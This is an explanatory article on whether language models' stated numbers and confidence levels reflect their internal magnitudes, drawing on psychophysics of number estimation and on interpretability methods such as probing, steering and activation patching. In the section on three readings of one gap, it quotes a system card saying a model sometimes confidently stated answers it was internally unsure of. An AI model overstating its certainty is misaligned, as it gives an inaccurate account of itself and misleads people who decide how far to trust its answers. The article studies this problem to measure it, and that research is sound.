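# Do language models' stated numbers and confidence levels report their internal magnitudes?

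## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People ask these models for numbers, such as the count of items in a list, the probability of an event, or the model's confidence in its own answer. The network's internal activity also carries information about quantity and likelihood, which does not always match the number in the reply.

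Suppose someone asks a model who directed an obscure film, then how sure it is, and the model answers with a name and "95%". They then ask the film question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model gives the same name in 60 of them. The share of repeated runs that give a particular answer is its sampling frequency, which researchers often use as a confidence score. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples scores 0.6. By that measure, confidence in the film answer should be about 60%, well below the 95% the model stated.

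Users read numbers like that 95% to decide how far to trust an answer, and they rely heavily on expressions of certainty (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). In a clinic, a model's admission of doubt can send a case to a doctor for review (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*). Most deployed models do not expose the probabilities behind their text, so researchers often have to prompt for a percentage or a label such as "Almost certain" (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*). Some assessments also ask a model to rate its own condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports interviews in which the model rates its sentiment about its circumstances from 1 (highly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (highly positive).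 The questionnaire in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) contains items such as "I am feeling anxious", which a model must answer with a single integer. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) observes that all these practices treat a number in a reply as a measurement of something inside the model.

### Three readings of one gap

An internal magnitude is a graded quantity, such as a size, count, probability or strength, that a system's internal state carries before the system answers. A stated number is the number, or the word standing for a number, in the answer. If it describes how likely the system's own answer is to be right, it is a stated confidence, which papers often call verbal or verbalized confidence. The response mapping is the rule that turns an internal magnitude into a stated number.

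These terms require only a graded quantity somewhere in the network's activity, not that the model believes or feels anything. This is a weaker requirement than having degrees of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judge it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model assigns 70% confidence to 200 of its answers and 140 of them are correct, its confidence is calibrated at that level.

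The 95% could have come about in three ways. The first is internal miscalibration, in which the model's internal confidence was about 0.95 and the model reported it correctly, but answers with that much internal confidence are right far less than 95% of the time. This is possible even though the name came back only 60 times, because repeated runs record a partly random choice of words, while the network may hold a separate estimate of whether the answer is right. The second is mapping distortion, in which the stated number rises with the internal magnitude but has the wrong value. In this case, the internal confidence would have been 0.60, and the model consistently states high numbers for middling values. The third is an unfaithful report, in which the internal magnitude does not determine the stated number at all. The model may say "95%" simply because that is what usually follows a question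 about confidence in its training text.

The invented figures below show each fault in a different model and include two more questions. Each cell lists the internal confidence first, then the stated confidence.

| Fault | Film question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal miscalibration | 0.95, stated as 95% | 0.80, stated as 80% | 0.50, stated as 50% |
| Mapping distortion | 0.60, stated as 95% | 0.40, stated as 85% | 0.20, stated as 70% |
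| Unfaithful report | 0.60, stated as 95% | 0.40, stated as 80% | 0.20, stated as 95% |

The film column shows "95%" three times, so it can't distinguish the models. Telling them apart requires several questions and some view of the internal value. Even then, the internally miscalibrated model looks flawless until its answers are checked against the correct ones. Repeated runs can't replace that check, because a model can give the same wrong name 100 times out of 100.

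The practical consequences also differ. A reader who knew the distorted mapping could translate a stated 95% back into an internal 0.60, and a stated 70% back into 0.20. This is impossible with the unfaithful model, because it states 95% for both 0.60 and 0.20. The faults can also occur together. If a model states 95% when its internal value is 0.80, and answers of that class are right 60% of the time, then the statement misreports the internal value and the internal value overstates the model's accuracy.

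Descriptions of real models often imply one reading without stating it. Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 5 sometimes "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". This wording means that the model was internally unsure but its statement did not show it. That excludes a purely internal miscalibration but leaves open whether the mapping was distorted or the report unfaithful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the term "readout failure" for an internal signal that exists but does not reach the output faithfully, which also covers both faults.

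Good calibration does not show that a model's stated confidence reports its internal state. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish calibration, which compares confidence with the outside world, from faithfulness, which compares the model's words with its internal state. When a model is faithful, "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again.

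A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Yona and colleagues give the example of a confidence score of 0.6 for every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones regardless of the numbers used. If the model's internal confidence varied from answer to answer, the constant score would also be unfaithful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) both warn that stated confidence can match error rates across a dataset and still misrepresent the model's uncertainty about a particular answer. This could happen through imitation, since a model could become calibrated by copying how a well-calibrated person talks, a point Keeling and Street discuss.

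Yona and colleagues call the opposite combination, faithful but wrong, an honest mistake. The model is internally confident and its wording conveys that confidence, but the answer is false.

### From the world to the number

The three faults occur at different points in a chain that runs from the world to an internal magnitude, and then to a stated number. Psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, has long divided human judgements in the same way. For example, a user might paste in a list of 40 names and ask how many there are. If the network's activity represents about 34, the first step has failed, and if the model then replies "50", the second step has failed too.

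The two errors can also cancel. If the true value is 40, the internal value is 34, and the response mapping shifts it up to the round number 40, the reply is correct even though both steps are wrong. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that either step is accurate.

For confidence, the first link connects the model's actual chance of being right with its internal confidence. This link fails when the network lacks the information to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, and Yona and colleagues conjecture that this lack may be hard to remedy for rare facts. They are more hopeful about the second link, which connects internal confidence with stated confidence. A model can report an internal confidence of 0.6 by detecting that value and mapping it to suitable words. This step takes place entirely within the system, so it doesn't require checking whether 0.6 matches the model's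 actual chance of being right.

The second link can fail for reasons other than a bad scale or a missing connection. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so any stated confidence is one of several that might have appeared, as Keeling and Street stress. A model might state "95%" in one run and "85%" in the next. The request for a rating also becomes part of the text that the network processes, so it may change the state that the user wanted to know about. Finally, researchers can't observe an internal magnitude directly and have to estimate it with instruments. When an estimate disagrees with a statement, the instrument may be at fault.

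### Looking inside the model

Understanding those instruments requires a rough picture of how a model produces text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's list based on that token and the ones before it. Later text cannot influence an earlier position, so the network's state at the film answer does not depend on a question about confidence that comes afterwards.

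A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds at one token and one layer, and the numbers in it are called activations. Many papers use "residual stream" for the running series of hidden states at a token. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. They take the hidden state over "Tower" at layer 20 and convert it into words as though it had come from the last layer. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, so information about the tower's location is present at that point, long before any of it appears in the output.

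After its last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", a model might assign 0.8 to "David" and, once "David" has been added to the text, 0.9 to "Fincher". The probability of the two-token answer is the product, 0.72. To write the answer, a program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Sampling frequency is how often an answer appears when this process is repeated many times. It also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, so a frequency such as 60 runs in 100 partly reflects the temperature chosen by whoever ran the model.

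Token probabilities and sampling frequencies are measured at the network's output. To measure a quantity further inside, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to read it from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a hidden state of three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the reading is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and training finds weights whose readings match known values, such as whether each of a thousand answers was correct.

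*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover 0.60 from the state behind the film answer while the model produces its stated "95%" from other information.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states and see how the output changes. *VIAS* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers collect hidden states from two contrasting sets of texts and take the difference between the two averages as the direction *v*. During a new run, they replace the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. For confidence, the contrasting sets would be answers with high and low stated confidence. If adding *v* raises the model's stated confidence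 about the film from 95% to 99%, and subtracting *v* lowers it to 70%, then something along that direction influences the number.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from its run on a different text. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. The model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the completion changes to "Paris", that one hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences.

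An unchanged completion is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that if a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one has no effect. They distinguish restoration, which tests sufficiency, from a test of necessity, in which the researcher copies activations from a disrupted run into an intact one and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Neither result implies the other, since a network may have a spare route that takes over when the usual one fails.

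Kumaran and colleagues adapt the method to confidence by swapping hidden states between questions. They take the state from just after an answer with low stated confidence and insert it at the same place after an answer with high stated confidence, without changing the text of the second question or answer. If the inserted state carries confidence, the stated confidence should fall. Because inserting any state from another question might disturb the output, they also swap states between pairs of high-confidence answers, where transferring confidence should barely change the number.

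## How psychophysics separates an internal magnitude from a stated number

Experimenters can rarely overwrite a person's internal state the way activation patching overwrites a model's hidden state, so psychophysics locates errors mostly by comparing stimuli with answers. One of its best-studied tasks is estimating numerosity, the number of items in a set. An experimenter flashes an array of dots too briefly for the viewer to count, and the viewer says how many there were.

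*Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) notes that people commonly answer "fifty" when asked how many dots are on a screen that shows 100 or even 200. They may have perceived too few dots, or they may have perceived the quantity accurately but attached the wrong number to it.

### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

Weber's law states that the smallest change a person can detect grows in proportion to the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. The spread of people's stated estimates similarly grows with the size of the estimates. In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous*, 33 participants' estimates averaged 10.6 for 10 items, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and 25.1 for 32 items, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The standard deviation was about a fifth of the mean in both cases.

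Weber's law is an approximation. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reanalysed an experiment with 10 to 80 dots and an older one in which people only had to tell two numerosities apart. In both, variability grew more slowly with numerosity than the law predicts.

Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, and S. S. Stevens proposed in 1957 that it grows as a power of the stimulus. Kopiske and Franz (2018), in *Comparing Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Number Lines*, explain that when the stimulus grows by a fixed factor, Fechner's function adds a fixed amount to the response, while Stevens's multiplies the response by a fixed factor. Under Fechner's function, going from 10 dots to 20 adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and so does going from 100 to 200. Under a power function with an exponent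 of 0.5, each doubling multiplies the response by 1.41.

The two laws are compatible if Fechner's describes the internal magnitude and Stevens's describes the number that people state.

### From dots to a number word

Dehaene's account has two stages. In the first, an array of *n* dots produces an internal value *x*, which varies from one viewing to the next. It is normally distributed with mean ln *n* and a standard deviation *w* that is the same for every *n*. This yields Weber's law, because the distance between two numerosities on the internal scale is ln *n*₂ − ln *n*₁, which depends only on their ratio. In human adults, *w* is about 0.15 to 0.20. If *w* is 0.17, about two thirds of the internal values for 100 dots correspond to between 84 and 119 dots.

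Recordings from monkeys support this first stage. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller found neurons that each fire most for a particular number of dots. Each neuron's firing rates form a symmetrical bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number, but not against the number itself.

The second stage is the response mapping. Véronique Izard and Dehaene describe it as a response grid, a set of borders that divide the internal scale into segments, each with its own number word. On an accurate grid, the border between "40" and "50" lies halfway between their logarithms, which corresponds to √(40 × 50), or about 44.7 dots. Most people's grids are inaccurate. In the model, a person's grid is the accurate one stretched by a factor *s* and shifted by *t*, so the person says *R* when the internal value is close to *s* ln *R* + *t*.

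A power law follows from these two assumptions. Leaving out the noise, the internal value is ln *n*, so

ln *n* = *s* ln *R* + *t*

ln *R* = (ln *n* − *t*) / *s*

*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*) · *n*^(1/*s*).

With *a* = e^(−*t*/*s*) and *b* = 1/*s*, this is *R* = *a*·*n*^*b*. Stretching the grid (*s* above 1) gives an exponent below 1. Noise multiplies the average answer by e^(*w*²/2*s*²), which typically raises it by one or two percent, but doesn't change the exponent.

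In *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers*, Chesney and Matthews (2018) showed 31 undergraduates arrays of 20 to 300 dots for 1.5 seconds each and asked how many there were. The median answers (*R*) for arrays of *n* dots fit *R* = 1.452·*n*^0.758, which gives the following values.

| Dots shown | Fitted answer | Share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
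| 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 200 | 81 | 40% |
| 300 | 110 | 37% |

Doubling the number of dots multiplies the answer by 2^0.758, or 1.69. The response grid's stretch *s* is 1/0.758, or 1.32. On this account, the internal value for 100 dots is right on average and the mapping alone turns it into "48", so anyone who knows the curve can convert a stated 48 back into 100. But a straight line, 0.327*n* + 13.7, fits the same medians equally well, so the fit doesn't establish that the curve is a power law.

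### Why the answers alone cannot locate the error

Let *f* be the function that turns *n* dots into an internal value, and *g* the response mapping. The experimenter sees only the answer, *R* = *g*(*f*(*n*)). For any invertible function *h*, we can change the encoding to *h*(*f*(*n*)) and the response mapping to *g*(*h*⁻¹(*x*)). Every answer stays the same, because the new mapping undoes *h* before applying *g*. The answers therefore determine the combination of *f* and *g* but not either function by itself, which is known as the identification problem.

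Each row below reproduces the whole of Chesney and Matthews's fitted curve.

| Account | Internal value for *n* dots | Value for 100 dots | Response mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic code | ln *n* | 4.61 | *R* = 1.452·e^(0.758*x*) |
| Linear code | *n* | 100 | *R* = 1.452·*x*^0.758 |
| Distorted perception | 1.452·*n*^0.758 | 47.6 | *R* = *x* |

If the viewer's code is logarithmic or linear, the viewer perceives 100 dots correctly but misstates the number. If the viewer's perception is distorted, the viewer has an impression of about 48 dots and reports it accurately.

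Variability doesn't show whether the internal scale is logarithmic or linear either. Constant noise on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to noise proportional to *n* on a linear one, and Dehaene concedes that the two models make almost identical predictions about behaviour. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued to him that even recordings from neurons can't separate them, since a neuron that optimally read a linear scale would show the same lopsided firing curve. Dehaene replies that this only postulates a deeper representation behind the one that researchers recorded, and that one could go on postulating deeper representations forever.

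More estimates of the same kind would not separate the internal magnitude from the stated number. That requires tasks that either avoid number words or change how people use them without changing what they see.

### Comparisons that need no number words

An experimenter can show two arrays and ask which has more dots. In the logarithmic model, the viewer picks the array with the larger internal value, and the probability of a correct choice is

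P = Φ( ln *r* / (√2 · *w*) ),

where *r* is the ratio of the larger number to the smaller and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *w* at 0.17, people should pick correctly between 15 and 18 dots 78% of the time, and equally often between 150 and 180. The response grid appears nowhere in the formula. A person who calls 100 dots "fifty" can do as well as anyone else.

Pierre Pica, Dehaene and others gave this task to French speakers and to the Munduruku, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words. The formula fitted both groups. In separate experiments, Manuela Piazza and colleagues asked people either whether an array had more or fewer dots than a fixed reference, or whether it had the same number. Dehaene obtains a *w* of 0.174 from the more-or-fewer task and 0.170 from the same-number task. We would expect two kinds of response to agree this closely if *w* belongs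 to the internal stage.

Comparisons between two arrays show how much information the internal value carries, and so whether that value is reliable even when the stated estimate is distorted. They can't determine whether the internal code is logarithmic or linear, because applying the same function *h* to every internal value leaves the arrays exactly as easy to tell apart.

People can also have biases in how they answer comparisons. After a viewer has looked at a dense pattern for a while, later arrays seem to contain fewer dots, which is called adaptation. After a sparse pattern, later arrays seem to contain more dots, but this effect is small enough that it might only be a change in how viewers answer. Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, tested this by recording confidence and reaction times along with the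 judgements. If adaptation changes how the dots look, viewers should be slowest and least confident on the pair they now judge equal. If it changes only how they answer, they should still be least confident on the pair they judged equal before adaptation. As their title indicates, they attribute the effect to the sensory representation.

### One labelled example

A second approach shifts the number words people give while keeping the dots they estimate the same. In *Calibrating the mental number line* (2008), Izard and Dehaene showed people one labeled array before asking them to estimate others. Yeo, Wilkey and Price describe the design in *Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities*. The label always read "30", but the array contained 25, 30 or 39 dots. Participants then estimated arrays of 9 to 100 dots. Those who had seen 25 dots under the label gave higher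 estimates across the whole range, and those who had seen 39 gave lower ones.

The response grid explains why one example can change answers for all quantities. If the example's label only shifts the grid, it multiplies every answer by the same factor. Starting from an accurate grid, calling 25 dots "30" multiplies all answers by 1.2, so 100 dots become "120". Calling 39 dots "30" multiplies them by 0.77, so 100 dots become "77". Real participants' answers may differ from these figures because the example can also change how stretched the grid is. Dehaene reports that everyone in Izard's data severely underestimated at first, and that one correct example brought their answers close to a straight line.

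A label on one array gives no visual information about the next array. Izard and Dehaene also found that people's ability to tell numerosities apart stayed fairly stable while their estimates changed. Together, these facts indicate that the change was in the response mapping. The case would be weaker without the discrimination result, because instructions can also affect the internal stage. *Endogenous Precision of the Number Sense* reports evidence, which its reviewers judged solid, that people quickly adjust how they encode numbers when an experimenter tells them about their environment.

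Even a suggestion about the range can change people's estimates. Jessica Sullivan and David Barner showed people 8 to 350 dots after telling them that the largest array would contain 75, 375 or 750. Most participants' estimates shifted towards the false maximum, but less for 8 and 12 dots than for 20 or more. Sullivan and Barner concluded that people learn small numbers one by one through experience but place large numbers by their position in the whole sequence.

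A single stretched and shifted grid is probably too simple a model, however. Yeo and colleagues tested 71 undergraduates before and after a misleading example and found that some of a person's estimates moved while those for nearby numerosities did not. In Izard and Dehaene's experiment, each person had two sessions with different examples labelled "30", and the order of the examples mattered. People whose second example contained more dots than the first lowered their estimates, but those whose second example contained fewer did not raise theirs. Participants also described deliberate strategies. The mapping therefore seems to depend partly on reasoning about the task.

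### A mapping that drifts

If people choose number words by a rule that one example can change, the rule may also change without one. Vul, Barner and Sullivan (2013) tested this in *Slow drift of individuals' magnitude-to-number mapping*. Each of 24 people completed 300 trials in about an hour. In each trial, they saw an array for a quarter of a second and typed a guess at the number of items, without feedback. The arrays averaged about 50 items, and small numbers were the most common.

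Most people were accurate up to about 10 dots. Above that, their estimates were usually too low, and the pattern of error differed from person to person. Vul and colleagues plotted each person's stated numbers against the true numbers on logarithmic axes and measured the slope over the inaccurate range. They estimated this slope separately from two halves of the trials and correlated the two estimates across the 24 people.

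The correlation was 0.83 between trials 1–150 and trials 151–300, but 0.97 between odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Both divisions use 150 trials per half, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Odd and even trials span the same hour, so a slow change in a person affects both equally, whereas the first and second halves measure the person at different times.

The drift is gradual, with a half-life that Vul and colleagues put at over 100 trials, or roughly ten minutes. Slopes estimated from only the first and last ten trials of the session still had a correlation of 0.57. Each person keeps a recognisable bias, but a correction fitted at the start of a session slowly loses accuracy.

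Attributing this drift to the mapping requires more evidence, because the participants only stated numbers. A slow change in how numerous the dots looked would have produced the same pair of correlations. Vul and colleagues rely on other evidence for the mapping. Feedback makes estimates less variable, which would be surprising if all the variability came from perception. The spread of their participants' answers also grew faster than the numbers, whereas the noise they attribute to the internal stage is constant relative to the number. An unstable slope would produce this faster growth, because it moves large estimates more than small ones. A decisive test would track discrimination and estimates over the same hour.

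### Stating a quantity and producing one

In a perception task, people see dots and state a number. Experimenters can also reverse this with a production task, in which people see a number and make an array to match. Crollen, Grade and colleagues gave 16 people both tasks, with lengths and durations as well as dots (*A common metric magnitude system for the perception and production of numerosity*, 2013).

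| Quantity | Average error when stating a number | Average error when producing the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | −32% | +48% |
| Length | −42% | +8% |
| Duration | −31% | +77% |

The opposite signs make sense if people use one mapping in both directions. With an average error of −32.4%, people estimate 100 dots as 67.6. Someone who reverses that mapping will make 100 dots when asked for 67.6, an excess of 48%. This matches the observed figure for dots, but partly by luck, since the same calculation predicts an excess of 73% for length and 44% for duration.

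In both dot tasks, participants turned a knob upwards from 1, so stopping too early would have given low values both times and can't explain the reversal. Stating and producing don't create the bias by themselves either. When 16 other people gave a letter's position in the alphabet, or the letter at a given position, their average errors were close to zero.

Reversal does not solve the identification problem, because the calculation uses only the combined function *g*(*f*(*n*)). Crollen and colleagues mention the possibilities that people perceive quantities as smaller than they are and produce extra to compensate, or that they lose accuracy in translating between a logarithmic sense of quantity and a more linear sense of number symbols.

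In *Unbounded number line estimation as a measure of numerical estimation*, Reinert, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 75 students on different response scales, measuring errors as a percentage of each task's range. Estimates of dots were 20% too low in perception and 21% too high in production. On a number line that showed only its start and the length of one unit, estimates were 15% too low in perception and 11% too high in production. On a line with both ends marked, 0 and 10,000, the errors shrank and the pattern reversed, with estimates 1% too high in perception and 2% too low in production. Reinert and colleagues suggest that people with two endpoints judge proportions, using the ends and the middle as landmarks. A confidence scale from 0 to 100 also has two marked ends.

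### Compressed answers without a compressed code

Researchers have often taken curved answers as evidence that the internal code is logarithmic. Because of the identification problem, this inference fails without further assumptions. *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding, Explain Nonlinear Number-to-Space* (Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues, 2021) offers another explanation for the curve. People who are unsure what they saw lean towards what they expect to see. They are less sure about large numbers, so their answers for those numbers shift further towards what they expect.

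An invented example shows how this can make answers flatten at high numbers even when the internal code is linear. Suppose the noise in the internal value is 20% of the number of dots, and the viewer expects about 50 dots, give or take 20. The best guess is a weighted average of the internal value and 50, with a weight of 20² / (20² + noise²) on the internal value. For 20 dots, the noise is 4 and the weight is 0.96, so the guess is 21. For 90 dots, the noise is 18 and the weight is only 0.55, so the guess is 72.

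If this is right, the curve should become flatter when people are less certain. *Location- and object-based attention enhance number estimation* reports such a change. Participants' placements on a number line followed a power law with an average exponent of 0.68 when dots appeared where participants were attending, 0.63 when the dots appeared elsewhere on the same object, and 0.51 when the dots appeared on a different object. A fixed logarithmic code would not explain this dependence on attention.

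Kopiske and Franz tried to find where the bend arises by combining different inputs with different ways of responding. In five experiments with 66 participants in total, people saw either digits or clouds of dots and responded by marking a ruler or, in the last experiment, typing a number. They placed digits on the ruler almost perfectly linearly, but their answers to dots were curved whether they marked the ruler or typed. Feedback improved accuracy only for a while, and the answers to dots stayed curved. Kopiske and Franz conclude that the bend arises between the dots and the internal magnitude. This conflicts with the response grid, which places the distortion after the internal magnitude.

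Their conclusion holds only if people convert both digits and dots into the same internal magnitude before placing them on the ruler. People may not do this for digits, since they can use arithmetic to place "100" at the middle of a ruler that ends at 200, without any sense of quantity. The finding that one label moves all estimates is still strong evidence that the response mapping can change, but it doesn't show that the mapping causes all of the original curvature.

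### Misjudged population shares

The same reasoning applies to quantities people know about rather than see. People tend to greatly overestimate the percentage of a country's population that belongs to a small minority, and to underestimate large majorities. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2018) offers rescaling as an alternative to the common explanation that people are ignorant or fear the minority. People may have reasonable information about a group's size and distort it when they turn it into a percentage.

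A share has a fixed top and bottom, so the power law needs a different form. Chesney and Matthews give a standard version, in which a true share *p* leads to a judged share of

*p*^β / ( *p*^β + (1 − *p*)^β ).

The judged share divided by its complement is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^β, so this is a power law applied to odds. Patalano (2023) describes the S-shaped curve it produces when β is below 1, and an extension by Hollands and Dyre that adds more reference points between the two ends. Chesney and Matthews found a β close to 0.6 when people placed dot arrays on a number line. With β at 0.6, the formula gives these values.

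| True share | Judged share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% |

On this account, someone who states 21% for a group that makes up 10% of the population may hold no false belief about that group. The error should depend only on the group's size, so the same person should also state about 21% for an uncontroversial group of equal size, such as left-handed people. If immigrants also make up 10% of the population and the person states 35% for them, rescaling explains 11 points of the error, and only the other 14 need an explanation specific to immigrants.

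The common part still has two possible explanations. The percentages may distort information the person has, or a person who knows little about either group may start from a middling percentage and adjust it only partway, which can produce the same curve. Comparisons also help distinguish these explanations. A respondent who can reliably say which of two groups is larger, even when their shares are close, has information that the percentages distort, while someone who is guessing near the middle will often get the order wrong.

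## Choosing which internal quantity to compare with the statement

An experimenter who shows a viewer 100 dots knows that the viewer's answer should be 100. A model's stated confidence has no such known number to match, so researchers must first choose which of the model's internal quantities to compare it with. They mostly use four, which can differ widely for the same answer. The figures below are invented examples for the film answer, for which the model stated 95% confidence.

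| Candidate | Value | Gap from the stated 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the exact reply | 0.30 | 65 points |
| Sampling frequency of the name | 0.60 | 35 points |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.72 | 23 points |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.67 | 28 points |

### Token probability of the answer

The token probability of a reply measures how likely the model is to write exactly that text, so it falls when the model can word the same answer in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In the film case, the bare name might have a probability of 0.30, a short phrase containing it 0.20 and a full sentence 0.10. The model then gives that name with a total probability of 0.60, but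 the token probability of the bare name is only 0.30.

Length also lowers the probability of a reply. Keeling and Street calculate that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. A long reply therefore has a probability close to zero even if every word in it was by far the most probable option.

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings solves most of this problem, and multiple-choice questions avoid it because the whole answer is one letter. Some replies are still hard to classify. For example, Wagner and Abend (2026) ask in *Express Your Doubts* what a string like "probably heads" should count towards.

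### Sampling frequency

Researchers can estimate the total probability of all wordings of an answer by sampling replies, grouping them by meaning, and calculating the fraction in each group. This does not require access to token probabilities. With 100 runs, a frequency of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question and used another language model to group the replies to factual questions.

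The result depends on settings outside the network. The network gives each token a score *x*, called a logit, and at temperature *T* the probability of token *k* is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T).

If two names have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1, the first name's probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at a temperature of 2. Some systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, which can make almost every reply the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the whole vocabulary.

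The comparison is harder when the model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case in five separate runs, then drew several probability ratings after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the ratings for a case came from differences between the passages. Sampling answers in fresh conversations therefore averages over many lines of reasoning, whereas a stated confidence follows only one. Researchers could restart the model from the end of that one passage, but if the passage already names the director, nearly every run will repeat the name.

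### Probability of "true"

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues popularised a third measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model answers a question. Researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability it assigns to the token "True". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right.

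Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.55 for "True", 0.10 for "true", 0.20 for "False", 0.05 for "false", 0.08 for "Probably" and 0.02 for everything else. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such a list into a degree of confidence:

- Counting only the main affirmative token gives 0.55.
- Adding its equivalents gives 0.65.
- Dividing that sum by the total for all affirmative and negative tokens gives 0.65 / 0.90, or 0.72.

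None of the rules accounts for "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Rephrasing the question can also change the probabilities, for instance if "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

This measure avoids the problem of split wordings because the claim is fixed in advance. However, it captures how the model judges an answer it is given, which is a different task from producing one. A model might rarely produce a name but readily accept it when shown.

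### A probe for correctness

For the fourth measure, researchers train a probe on hidden states from answers they have marked right or wrong. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), converts the probe's weighted sum *s* into a probability. A sum of 0.7, as in the earlier three-activation example, gives a probability of 0.67.

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, it might detect that a question is about an obscure film and correctly predict that the model will answer it incorrectly, even if the model didn't use this information to set its stated confidence.

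A second problem is that a correctness probe can hide internal miscalibration. It is trained on labels that record whether each answer is right, so its readings will roughly match the model's accuracy on similar questions, whatever the model's internal confidence. If that confidence is nearly 100% for a class of answers but only 60% of them are right, a well-trained probe reads 0.60.

### Likely text and likely claims

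Token probability and sampling frequency both indicate how likely a model is to write something. Whether they also indicate how likely a claim is to be true depends on the model's training.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the network so that its token probabilities match the text in a large collection. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the ideal result gives each passage a probability equal to its relative frequency in the language. A high probability then means that a passage is typical, and the training objective has no term for whether it is true of the world. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. They also cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth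 is flat. A model that reproduced the public's opinions exactly would say so in about a tenth of its replies on the subject.

Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions and give good answers, which changes what its probabilities should be. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model must predict one toss. If it answers "heads" with probability *q*, its expected accuracy is

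0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model predicting the flips is most accurate when it always answers "heads", which makes it right 70% of the time. A model that answered "heads" only 70% of the time would be right 58% of the time. The most accurate model therefore gives "heads" a token probability of 1, and it can still correctly state that the chance of heads is 70%.

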